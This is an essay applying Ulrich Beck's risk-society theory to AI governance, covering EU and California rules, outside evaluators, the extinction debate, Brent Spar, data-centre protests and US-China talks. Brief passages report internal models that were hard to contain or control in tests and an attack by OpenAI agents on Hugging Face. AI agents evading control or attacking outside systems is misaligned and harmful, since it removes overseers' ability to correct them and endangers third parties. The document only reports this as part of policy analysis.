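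Governments have begun to define some of these risks themselves. The European Union's AI Act has a category of "systemic risk" for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The category covers large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the category.

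Lawmakers chose computing power because it is easy to count, but it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. A company that finds a method needing a third of the computation can train an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. *Systemic AI risks* (2025), the abstract of a talk at a sociology conference in Rotterdam, argues that the meaning of "systemic" risk remains vague. EU law ties the word to capabilities for AI models and to the way content spreads for online platforms. The abstract also proposes that AI differs from the dangers of Beck's risk society in the source of its uncertainty. Uncertainty about a new disease comes from the environment or from human ignorance, whereas uncertainty about general-purpose AI seems to come from the systems' raw capabilities, which are not limited to any particular use.

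Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It names four systemic risks that developers should always assess: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, three months after it had dropped persuasion, a similar danger, from its own list. The evidence about persuasion had hardly changed in that time, but different people had written the two lists. Under the code, each company still sets the level of risk it will accept.

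Definitions also determine how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it defines an incident as catastrophic if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or if damage exceeds $1 billion. OpenAI's framework covers harm to thousands of people or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the California law but would fall below OpenAI's threshold.

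The companies now disagree about how to measure danger. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures but objected that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice of measure, though that does not make either wrong.

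### Who may look, and who may publish

Until recently, outside evaluators saw mostly what a company chose to show them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

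Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. But the law requires banks to admit examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If the Ministry of Agriculture had admitted outside scientists on such terms in 1987, they might well have published their doubts years earlier, unless the ministry had considered those doubts confidential.

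An episode at OpenAI in October shows how much depends on what a company treats as confidential. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. All three feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

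The public accounts do not settle who is right. A company has real secrets to protect, and a researcher who thinks the public is in danger may be careless with them. But the dispute was over what OpenAI should tell its own evaluator, and OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and imposed the penalty. California's law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to superiors who can act on it. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so a researcher who takes a concern to METR first may have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general.

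Access also helps only if somebody inside understands the system. White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that developers are partly ignorant too. They describe a student's program that seemed to recognize photographs of animals but had learned to detect the blurred backgrounds that wildlife photographers use. They think that however good the research becomes, nobody will be able to test everything before release, each discovery will reveal more that researchers do not know, and some surprises will be impossible to anticipate.

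White and Lidskog conclude from this that regulation should be modest and draw on many kinds of expertise, and that organizations using AI should limit the damage it could do when it fails. This approach suits AI better than the British approach suited beef, because it does not wait for proof. But it is easier to apply to a hospital's diagnostic software than to a model that could help make a weapon, where one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Their article is about the limits of knowledge, but it sets aside hypothetical "superintelligence" at the start in favour of more familiar systems. That was reasonable in 2021, but it was also a decision about which risks counted.

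### The dispute over extinction

Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics asked why companies would advertise such a danger in their own products. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024), a paper by five bioethicists, describes a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the ethical debate about it. The paper also notes who is missing from that debate, citing a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles that found none from African or South American countries. The bioethicists think talk of extinction diverts attention from harms already happening, particularly to disadvantaged people.

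AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extinction is a convenient danger for companies to worry about, because either AI stays under control and their profits are safe, or it does not and profits no longer matter. Discrimination, poor working conditions and data centres' water use, by contrast, could cost them money now. The group also objects to calculations that multiply a guessed probability by an almost infinite number of future people, since no present injustice can outweigh the result.

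In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) criticizes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals already reason this way when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack would be worse.

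He illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and its managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials responded with open disdain, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

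Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He concludes that anyone who wants to set extinction aside should be extremely confident that it will not happen, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that confident. Price argues from the burden of proof and does not mention Beck. But in Beck's terms, an influential journal that sorts dangers into "actual" ones and fearmongering is using the power to define what counts as a risk, just as a company does.

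Price's argument does not depend on counting future people, so AlgorithmWatch's objection about them does not defeat it. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means an average of eight million deaths. AlgorithmWatch is right that such probabilities come from polling experts and not from counting past cases, but dismissing the danger also means assuming a probability, and a very low one. The rule's weakness is that any imagined catastrophe can meet a low threshold if it is big enough. Price relies on experts to filter out the absurd ones, "insofar as you can tell who they are", and deciding who is an expert raises Beck's first group of questions again.

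In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about catastrophic dangers worried more about them but no less about present harms such as bias and disinformation. This answers the claim as far as the public is concerned. It does not show how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money, and attention is scarcer in both cases. AlgorithmWatch cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, which is a large sum for campaigners but tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI.

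The charge of self-interest fits company leaders better than it fits others who give such warnings. Researchers who quarrel with their employers over safety gain little from warning of danger, and three of them lost their jobs in October. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Jecker and colleagues want extinction taken seriously alongside other problems, AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, and Price wants a single community to work on both kinds of risk. They still disagree, mainly about which harms should come first in funding and law.

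### A concept that fits every outcome

Relations of definition can seem to explain whatever happens. A company can be said to be protecting its product when it plays down a danger and capturing the debate when it plays the danger up. White and Lidskog come close to this problem when they predict that social scientists who tolerate industry's interference will become its instruments and those who resist will be excluded. Both do happen, but a theory that predicts both cannot be used to distinguish an honest evaluator from a captured one.

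Beck made the problem worse in some of his later writing. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) he wrote that "there is no ontology of risk", meaning that risks, unlike things, exist only in conflicts between those who take them and those who suffer them. This follows from his definition of risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. Yet British beef was infected in 1989, whatever ministers and scientists anticipated. Without appealing to that fact, Beck could say that the ministers won an argument in 1989 and lost it in 1996, but not that they had been wrong.

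In the same article he claimed that each new catastrophe makes the power to define risks more visible and raises the question of how to democratize it. This claim is more useful because it could be proved wrong. It held up fairly well in Britain, where the government moved food safety from the Ministry of Agriculture to a new Food Standards Agency in 2000. At OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluators gained more access within months of the July attack, though the companies set the terms.

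The concept can also be tested when different people judge the same evidence. OpenAI and the drafters of the European code disagreed about manipulation within three months, as Beck would expect. His comparison with Marx also suggests that the definition will favour whoever makes the product, but the record is mixed. Two decisions cost the producers money: the British offal ban, which went further than the scientists had asked, and Anthropic's stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, which it adopted without proof that the model needed them.

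## How do people outside government come to decide about technology?

In the last chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck sets out the idea of sub-politics, his word for decisions that reshape society although no parliament or government makes them. For example, no parliament ever voted on whether the world should have microelectronics. Companies invested, engineers designed the chips, and governments dealt with the results.

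In Beck's account, industrial society gave each person two roles. As citizens, people voted and could help remove a government. As workers, buyers or investors, they pursued their own interests, and they treated the results as economics or technology, not politics. They accepted this because new machines were visibly making most of them richer. In Beck's words, "Progress replaces voting". Unions and employers argued about "social consequences" such as lost jobs or damaged health, but did not question the machines themselves.

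Beck also explained why parliaments get involved late. A company has to hide its plans from competitors, so politicians usually learn of a technology after the money is committed. By then, anyone who objects is threatening an investment and the jobs that depend on it. The government can subsidize the technology or soften its effects, and it has to defend to voters the outcome of a choice it did not make.

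Medicine was Beck's extreme case, because doctors control the research, train their successors and apply the results in their own clinics. By early 1984, German doctors had achieved more than 500 births through in vitro fertilization, while expert commissions were still writing reports on its possible consequences. Beck compared this to debating a law after it has taken effect. He did not think the doctors were seizing power, because a geneticist in a clinic is an employee who cares about her career and medical progress and does not see the upheaval in family life.

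The same example shows that he underrated parliaments. In 1990 the German parliament passed the Embryo Protection Act, which made it a crime for doctors to use donated eggs and limited how many embryos they could transfer at a time. The law came about eight years after the first IVF birth in West Germany, but doctors had to obey it.

### Power from above and from below

Companies and professions exercise sub-politics from above, while protest movements, consumers and employees exercise it from below. Beck thought democracy's own success had made this possible, because people who had won the right to sue, publish and assemble began to use those rights between elections. Courts reviewed decisions about nuclear plants, and officials ignored expensive studies until the news magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote about them. In *The Reinvention of Politics*, first published in German in 1993, Beck also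 counted environmental protest, the family and relations between men and women as sub-politics.

Beck's term "subpolitics" covers both companies and social movements, but the two have very unequal power. A company can introduce a new technology, normally without persuading the public first. A movement can usually only stop it, delay it or move it elsewhere, and has to persuade a great many people to do so.

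Movements also need their own experts, and Beck explained how they got them by distinguishing two stages of science. In the first, primary scientization, scientists applied their methods to nature, tradition and folk knowledge. When something went wrong, they could blame untamed nature or ignorant people and treat the failure as a reason for more research. They doubted each other's results in private but presented them to outsiders as settled, partly because clients pay for knowledge, not doubt.

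In reflexive scientization, scientists study the effects of earlier science. A biologist who finds pesticide in birds' eggs is investigating the work of chemists, and the chemists respond with methodological objections. Such disputes used to stay inside a discipline but now take place in public. Conservation groups had existed since the start of industrialization, but people had dismissed them as backward. That changed in the United States when biologists such as Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) sold 100,000 copies in three months, gave them scientific arguments.

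Everyone then depends more on science in general and less on any particular finding. A judge who picks one expert witness over another may already have partly decided the case. Beck welcomed the chance for laypeople to question experts, but he worried that sponsors and politicians could pick the findings that suit them, and that anybody could use a few stock methodological objections to dismiss unwelcome results. He went further and declared that science had become incapable of truth, which is much harder to accept, since experts sometimes disagree because nobody has yet properly measured what they disagree about.

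### The Brent Spar

That was the case with the Brent Spar, a 14,500-tonne floating oil store in the North Sea that Shell no longer needed. In February 1995 the British government announced that it would let Shell sink it in the Atlantic, about 240 kilometres northwest of the Hebrides, in some 2,300 metres of water. Britain had notified other European governments beforehand, and reportedly none objected, as the historian Hacke (2023) recounts.

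On 11 April about a dozen Greenpeace people met in Amsterdam and quickly decided to occupy the Brent Spar buoy. Schoon and Crawshaw (1995) reported in *Brent Spar Affair* that managers at offshore engineering companies had been complaining to Greenpeace's oil campaigner, because scrapping the buoy on land would have brought them work. Activists boarded it at the end of April. Greenpeace feared a precedent for other old installations and asked why Shell could use the sea as a dustbin when households had to sort their rubbish. These were its main arguments, rather than claims about quantities.

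German drivers boycotted Shell, and its sales in Germany fell by half. People damaged fifty German petrol stations, firebombing two and shooting at one, and Greenpeace had to remind its supporters that it rejected violence. On 20 June Royal Dutch/Shell's four most senior executives met the head of Shell UK in The Hague, and the company gave up the plan. Britain's prime minister, John Major, called Shell "wimps" for backing down.

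Beck later treated the boycott as a model of sub-politics on a global scale. There is much to support this view, since drivers with no vote in Britain had overturned a decision that the British government had approved. But Schoon and Crawshaw concluded that, although the boycott was important, the German, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments had decided the matter by siding with Greenpeace. Shell had spent the days before it backed down trying to win those governments over and had realized that it was failing. Governments also made the result permanent, with a moratorium on such dumping in 1995 and a ban covering all steel installations in 1998.

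Those governments had raised no objection before Greenpeace acted, so neither explanation works alone. The campaign persuaded ministers, who then helped to persuade Shell. Beck had already asked, in the seventh chapter of *The Reinvention of Politics*, whether sub-politics reaches only as far as politics backs it with law and money. For the Brent Spar, the answer is largely yes.

### How much oil?

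On 16 June Greenpeace claimed that more than 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board, while Shell estimated 53 tonnes. In September Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace UK, apologized to Shell in a letter quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995). Oily sludge had blocked the vent pipes of two tanks, so the activists could not sample them, and they had sampled the inlet of another tank instead of the tank itself. Melchett still maintained that Shell's scientific case for dumping was fundamentally flawed.

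Greenpeace had also complained that nobody independent had checked the buoy, so Shell paid the Norwegian certification company Det Norske Veritas £200,000 to inspect it. According to The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste*, the inspectors put the oil at 74 to 103 tonnes. This was up to twice Shell's estimate, while Greenpeace's estimate was more than fifty times too high. But the inspectors also thought the light fittings might contain up to eight kilograms of PCBs, a persistent and highly toxic group of chemicals. Shell had estimated less than twenty grams. Both sides accepted the findings.

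Greenpeace's mistake probably changed the outcome very little, since it published the figure only four days before Shell gave way, when the boycott had already spread and foreign ministers supported it. The mistake did more harm to Greenpeace, which lost the trust of many journalists and supporters in Britain. The affair is still evidence against the idea that consumers are good judges of technical questions, because drivers made up their minds months before anyone had a reliable inventory. Shell said that even ten times its estimate of the pollutants would not have been a significant threat at that depth, and the oceanographer Rice (1996) argued in *The beached buoy* that the company was right, though for the wrong reasons.

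No inventory could answer the separate question of whether industry should be allowed to leave its rubbish in the ocean at all. In its *Brent Spar Dossier*, Shell concluded that independent scientists had supported it but that it had failed to win public acceptance.

### Warnings from inside AI companies

Beck wanted engineers to be able to report the dangers they see at work, because outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to recognize a risk. He thought people should fight for the right to criticize their own profession or employer, as they had fought for the right to strike.

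Staff at AI companies have been warning the public about the technology, often as they leave. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI late in 2024, wrote in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. Semafor quoted the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 as warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Resigning draws attention, but the person loses access to the evidence and the company can hire a replacement. Staff who stay and speak out can lose their jobs, as three OpenAI researchers did in October.

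On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

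Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic itself pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, though it might be the cautious choice. The company would also go on using the model while customers, journalists and most legislators could not see it, whereas parliaments could at least see in vitro fertilization once it had happened.

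Employees know more than almost anyone else about these systems, so their alarm is better evidence than a poll or a protest. But many own shares in their employer, so they are not neutral. The most effective action AI staff have ever taken was to restore a chief executive, not to slow development. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days.

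### Data centres and opinion polls

People outside AI companies have had the most success in opposing data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The complaints are mostly about water, noise, farmland and electricity bills, and opponents come from both parties.

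In August 2025 residents of Tucson, Arizona, persuaded their city council to vote unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data centre whose developer wanted city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and switched to a design that needs little water. State regulators approved its electricity contract in December. The residents had won a concession on water but had not stopped the project. Even that concession came through an elected council, which had a say because a data centre needs land, power and permits, whereas training a new model inside an existing data centre requires no local vote.

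Americans as a whole are more opposed to the pace of AI than these local disputes suggest. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 32-country Ipsos survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

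Yet more than a billion people use AI, so what people tell pollsters has not led to anything like the boycott of Shell. This may be because a boycott works best against a single company, and the poll answers are about the whole industry. Drivers could punish Shell by buying much the same petrol from a company that had not asked to sink a buoy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast does nothing to slow it by switching from ChatGPT to a rival product. Many people also use AI because their employer has bought it or because it is built into software they already have.

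### Who gave them the right?

Nobody elected the dozen people who met in Amsterdam. Shell had a permit from a government that voters could remove, while Greenpeace had only its supporters. A boycott also gives more say to people who buy more, and none to people without a car. An AI researcher who resigns in protest speaks only for herself, however good her reasons. Beck answered that politics had lost its centre for good, and that people no longer settled the future mainly in parliaments and governments. This is a fair description, but a group's success in deciding something does not show that it had a right to decide it.

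The charge also applies to companies, and more strongly, because their decisions have wider effects. Four executives in The Hague decided what to do with one buoy, while the leaders of a few AI companies decide how capable the next models will be, when to release them and which safeguards are enough. They also influence the debate about whether to continue. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, suggested that the world might benefit from slower development, provided its peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Days earlier, it had filed confidentially to go public. Critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing". Anthropic may well have meant it, and OpenAI has since proposed limits of its own, but in both cases a company set the terms of public debate about its own business.

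Companies can also turn public participation to their own use. The engineering firms that complained to Greenpeace wanted the scrapping contract. In his 2006 lecture, Beck harshly criticized governments and companies that leave the choice over genetically modified food to the "responsible consumer". He thought they had failed to settle whether the food was safe and were passing the problem to shoppers, who had no means of settling it either. Asking people to choose their AI products wisely also leaves them with a safety question they can't settle.

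Governments still have powers that these groups lack. Beck acknowledged in 1986 that the state kept its monopoly over foreign and military policy and over the use of force at home. In October 2026, as CBS News reported, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. As Beck would have predicted, the commission was asking about systems the companies had already built, but they could not lawfully ignore its subpoenas the way they could ignore a poll or a resignation.

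## Do global dangers lead states to cooperate?

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has no such power over an AI company in Hangzhou. Governments face this difficulty with every danger that crosses borders, but Beck thought the danger itself could help them overcome it. In his 2006 lecture he said that people who see risk everywhere can only deny it, sink into apathy, or change how they live and govern. He called the third response the cosmopolitan moment, an opening for cooperation across borders.

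### An ideal and a fact

Immanuel Kant thought people ought to order the world as one community. Beck distinguished this cosmopolitan ideal from what he called enforced cosmopolitanization, the fact that dangers connect people even when they want nothing to do with each other. The Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, for example, left German farmers unable to sell their lettuce.

Beck divided the cosmopolitan moment into six components:

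1. Involuntary enlightenment. A disaster shows people what no movement could make them see, as Hurricane Katrina did with American poverty.
2. Enforced communication. People who would rather ignore each other have to talk. Oil companies, for example, now face international campaigners before they open a field.
3. Political catharsis. Shared grief can soften old enmities. Beck's main example was the warmth between Greece and Turkey after earthquakes struck both in 1999.
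4. Enforced cosmopolitanism. Dangers join the fates of distant strangers.
5. A wake-up call about failed government. After Chernobyl, the Asian financial crisis, September 11 and Katrina, people around the world asked whether a minimal state was enough.
6. Alternative government. States ally with citizens' movements instead of with global capital, and bind themselves to one another in order to regain power that none of them has alone.

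Only the sixth explains how states might govern together, and Beck said in the lecture that he could merely outline it. In the 2009 article, he argued that no nation can master its problems alone and that acting alone is also bad economics. With the Iraq War in mind, he wrote that a government that ignores other states loses legitimacy, which raises its costs, whereas partners share them. He insisted that this was political realism, and told the Munich group that the choice was now "cooperate or fail".

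The evidence for catharsis is mixed. The Greek and Turkish foreign ministers had begun talking earlier in the summer of 1999, so the earthquakes helped a thaw that was already under way. Beck also mentioned the peace in the Indonesian province of Aceh after the tsunami of December 2004. The same tsunami killed more than 30,000 people in Sri Lanka, where the government and the Tamil Tigers argued over who should distribute aid, and their civil war resumed in 2006.

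### The ozone treaty

The best evidence for Beck's claim that global dangers lead states to cooperate is that governments agreed to stop making CFCs, the coolants that destroy the ozone layer. He opened his 2006 lecture with CFCs but never mentioned the agreement.

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna on protecting the ozone layer, which committed them to little more than research. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out these CFCs completely, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations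 has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

Public alarm over the ozone hole surely helped. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had left the hole out of their talks because nobody had yet proved what caused it. They agreed to act before they had proof, as Beck would have wanted, and they could afford to. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited American government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had made cuts, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion.

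Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It began to support international limits in 1986, when it saw that substitutes were possible and expected to sell them. Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it, so countries that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers.

China and India were harder to persuade, because they expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people and saw no reason to pay for damage that other countries had caused. In 1990 rich countries offered a fund of $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

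Cheating was also detectable, because nature does not produce these gases. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although no government admitted to new production. Within a year they had traced about half of the rise to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and emissions fell again.

### Why climate talks achieved less

Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, five years after the Montreal Protocol, and many of the same diplomats took part. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries were to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The American Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set no limits on developing countries' emissions, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for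 missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. The world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 1990 and about 38 billion in 2025.

Awareness does not explain the difference, since by the 2000s people had heard far more about climate change than they ever had about CFCs. Sunstein used estimates that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since greatly raised their estimates of climate damage, but at the time a senator who fully believed the scientists could still have voted against the treaty.

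Suppose each of ten equal countries can spend $50 to prevent $100 of damage that would be spread evenly over all ten. If every country does so, each pays $50 and avoids $100 of damage. But a country that drops out saves $50 and loses only the $10 of protection that its own spending gave it, so it comes out $40 ahead. All ten governments may therefore fear the danger equally, know that they would be better off cooperating, and still do nothing.

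The result changes if the cut costs $5, because every country then makes it, even alone. The United States was in a similar position on CFCs. The result also changes if the other countries impose a trade penalty of more than $40 on any country that drops out, because staying in is then the better choice. This was the purpose of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

Beck argued that cooperation is "ultimately to everyone's benefit", and in the example it is. The main gap in his account is that he did not explain why any one government would keep to the agreement when it does better by leaving the burden to others. Enforced cosmopolitanization cannot explain this, because ozone depletion and climate change both tied every country to every other, yet the ozone treaty worked much better.

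Cheaper substitutes have since helped to limit climate change, though less than they helped to protect the ozone layer. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, and the UN Environment Programme's projection of warming this century has fallen from between 3 and 3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement to about 2.8°C under current policies. Countries can build solar plants because they are cheap, without any cosmopolitan feeling.

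### AI summits and the United Nations

In November 2023 Britain invited governments to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It looked like a cosmopolitan moment. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The organizers had renamed the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. None of the four summits produced binding limits on what a company may build.

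The United Nations has set up its own bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts from all regions, which published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may miss their chance if they wait until the evidence is beyond doubt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Days later, governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting previewed in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). New co-chairs are already consulting on a second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

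In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that stopping this one incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for states protecting each other against threats to peace.

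Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel must be independent enough for scientists to trust and close enough to politics for governments to use. He cites climate change and biodiversity as fields where this balance can lead countries to act together. The climate record suggests that such a panel may achieve less than he hopes. The UN's climate panel has given governments an agreed account of the science since 1990, but emissions rose for most of that time, because a lack of information is not the problem for the countries in the example above.

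### Washington and Beijing

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments would matter more than any summit declaration. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May meeting produced no signed agreement on AI guardrails, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

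In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it artificial intelligence throughout. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

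In a speech before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, he announced that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations, which would leave out most individual strikes.

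Beck's second component, enforced communication, describes this well, since the two rivals distrust each other and still have a good deal of contact. But the two governments fear different things. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beck noticed something similar in 2006, when Europeans worried about the climate and Americans about terrorism, and each thought the other hysterical.

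Rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models this way on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The presidents agreed to their dialogue less than three weeks after the accusation.

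### Which conditions AI meets

The differences between the ozone and climate treaties give a rough way of judging the prospects for one on AI.

| Condition | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | Low once substitutes appeared | High at first, now falling | A country or company that slows down may lose its lead |
| Producers | A few chemical firms | Nearly everybody | A few leading developers, with others copying them |
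| Checking | Instruments detect the gases in the air | Fairly easy for fossil fuels, harder for forests and methane | Large data centres are visible, but not what runs inside them |
| Benefit of acting alone | Very large for the United States | Small for most countries | Large against accidents at home, small against a rival's system |
| Pressure on outsiders | A trade ban that ended when they joined | Little, apart from Europe's new carbon charge on imports | Chip controls, which are not tied to a safety agreement |

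AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers. The most advanced chips are also made with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, so governments could in principle count the chips and find out where the largest training runs happen. But they could not easily learn what a company does with a finished model it keeps for its own use.

The greatest obstacle to cooperation is what states would have to give up. No government wanted to emit more carbon dioxide than its rivals as an end in itself, but both Washington and Beijing want the strongest AI. When Anthropic suggested slower development in June, it made this conditional on its peers doing the same. A company that slowed down alone would be like the one country that pays $50 to gain $10.

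The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and a country could escape the restrictions by joining. Chip controls could give countries a similar reason to cooperate on AI safety, but American officials use them to keep China behind, and there is no safety commitment China can make in return for chips.

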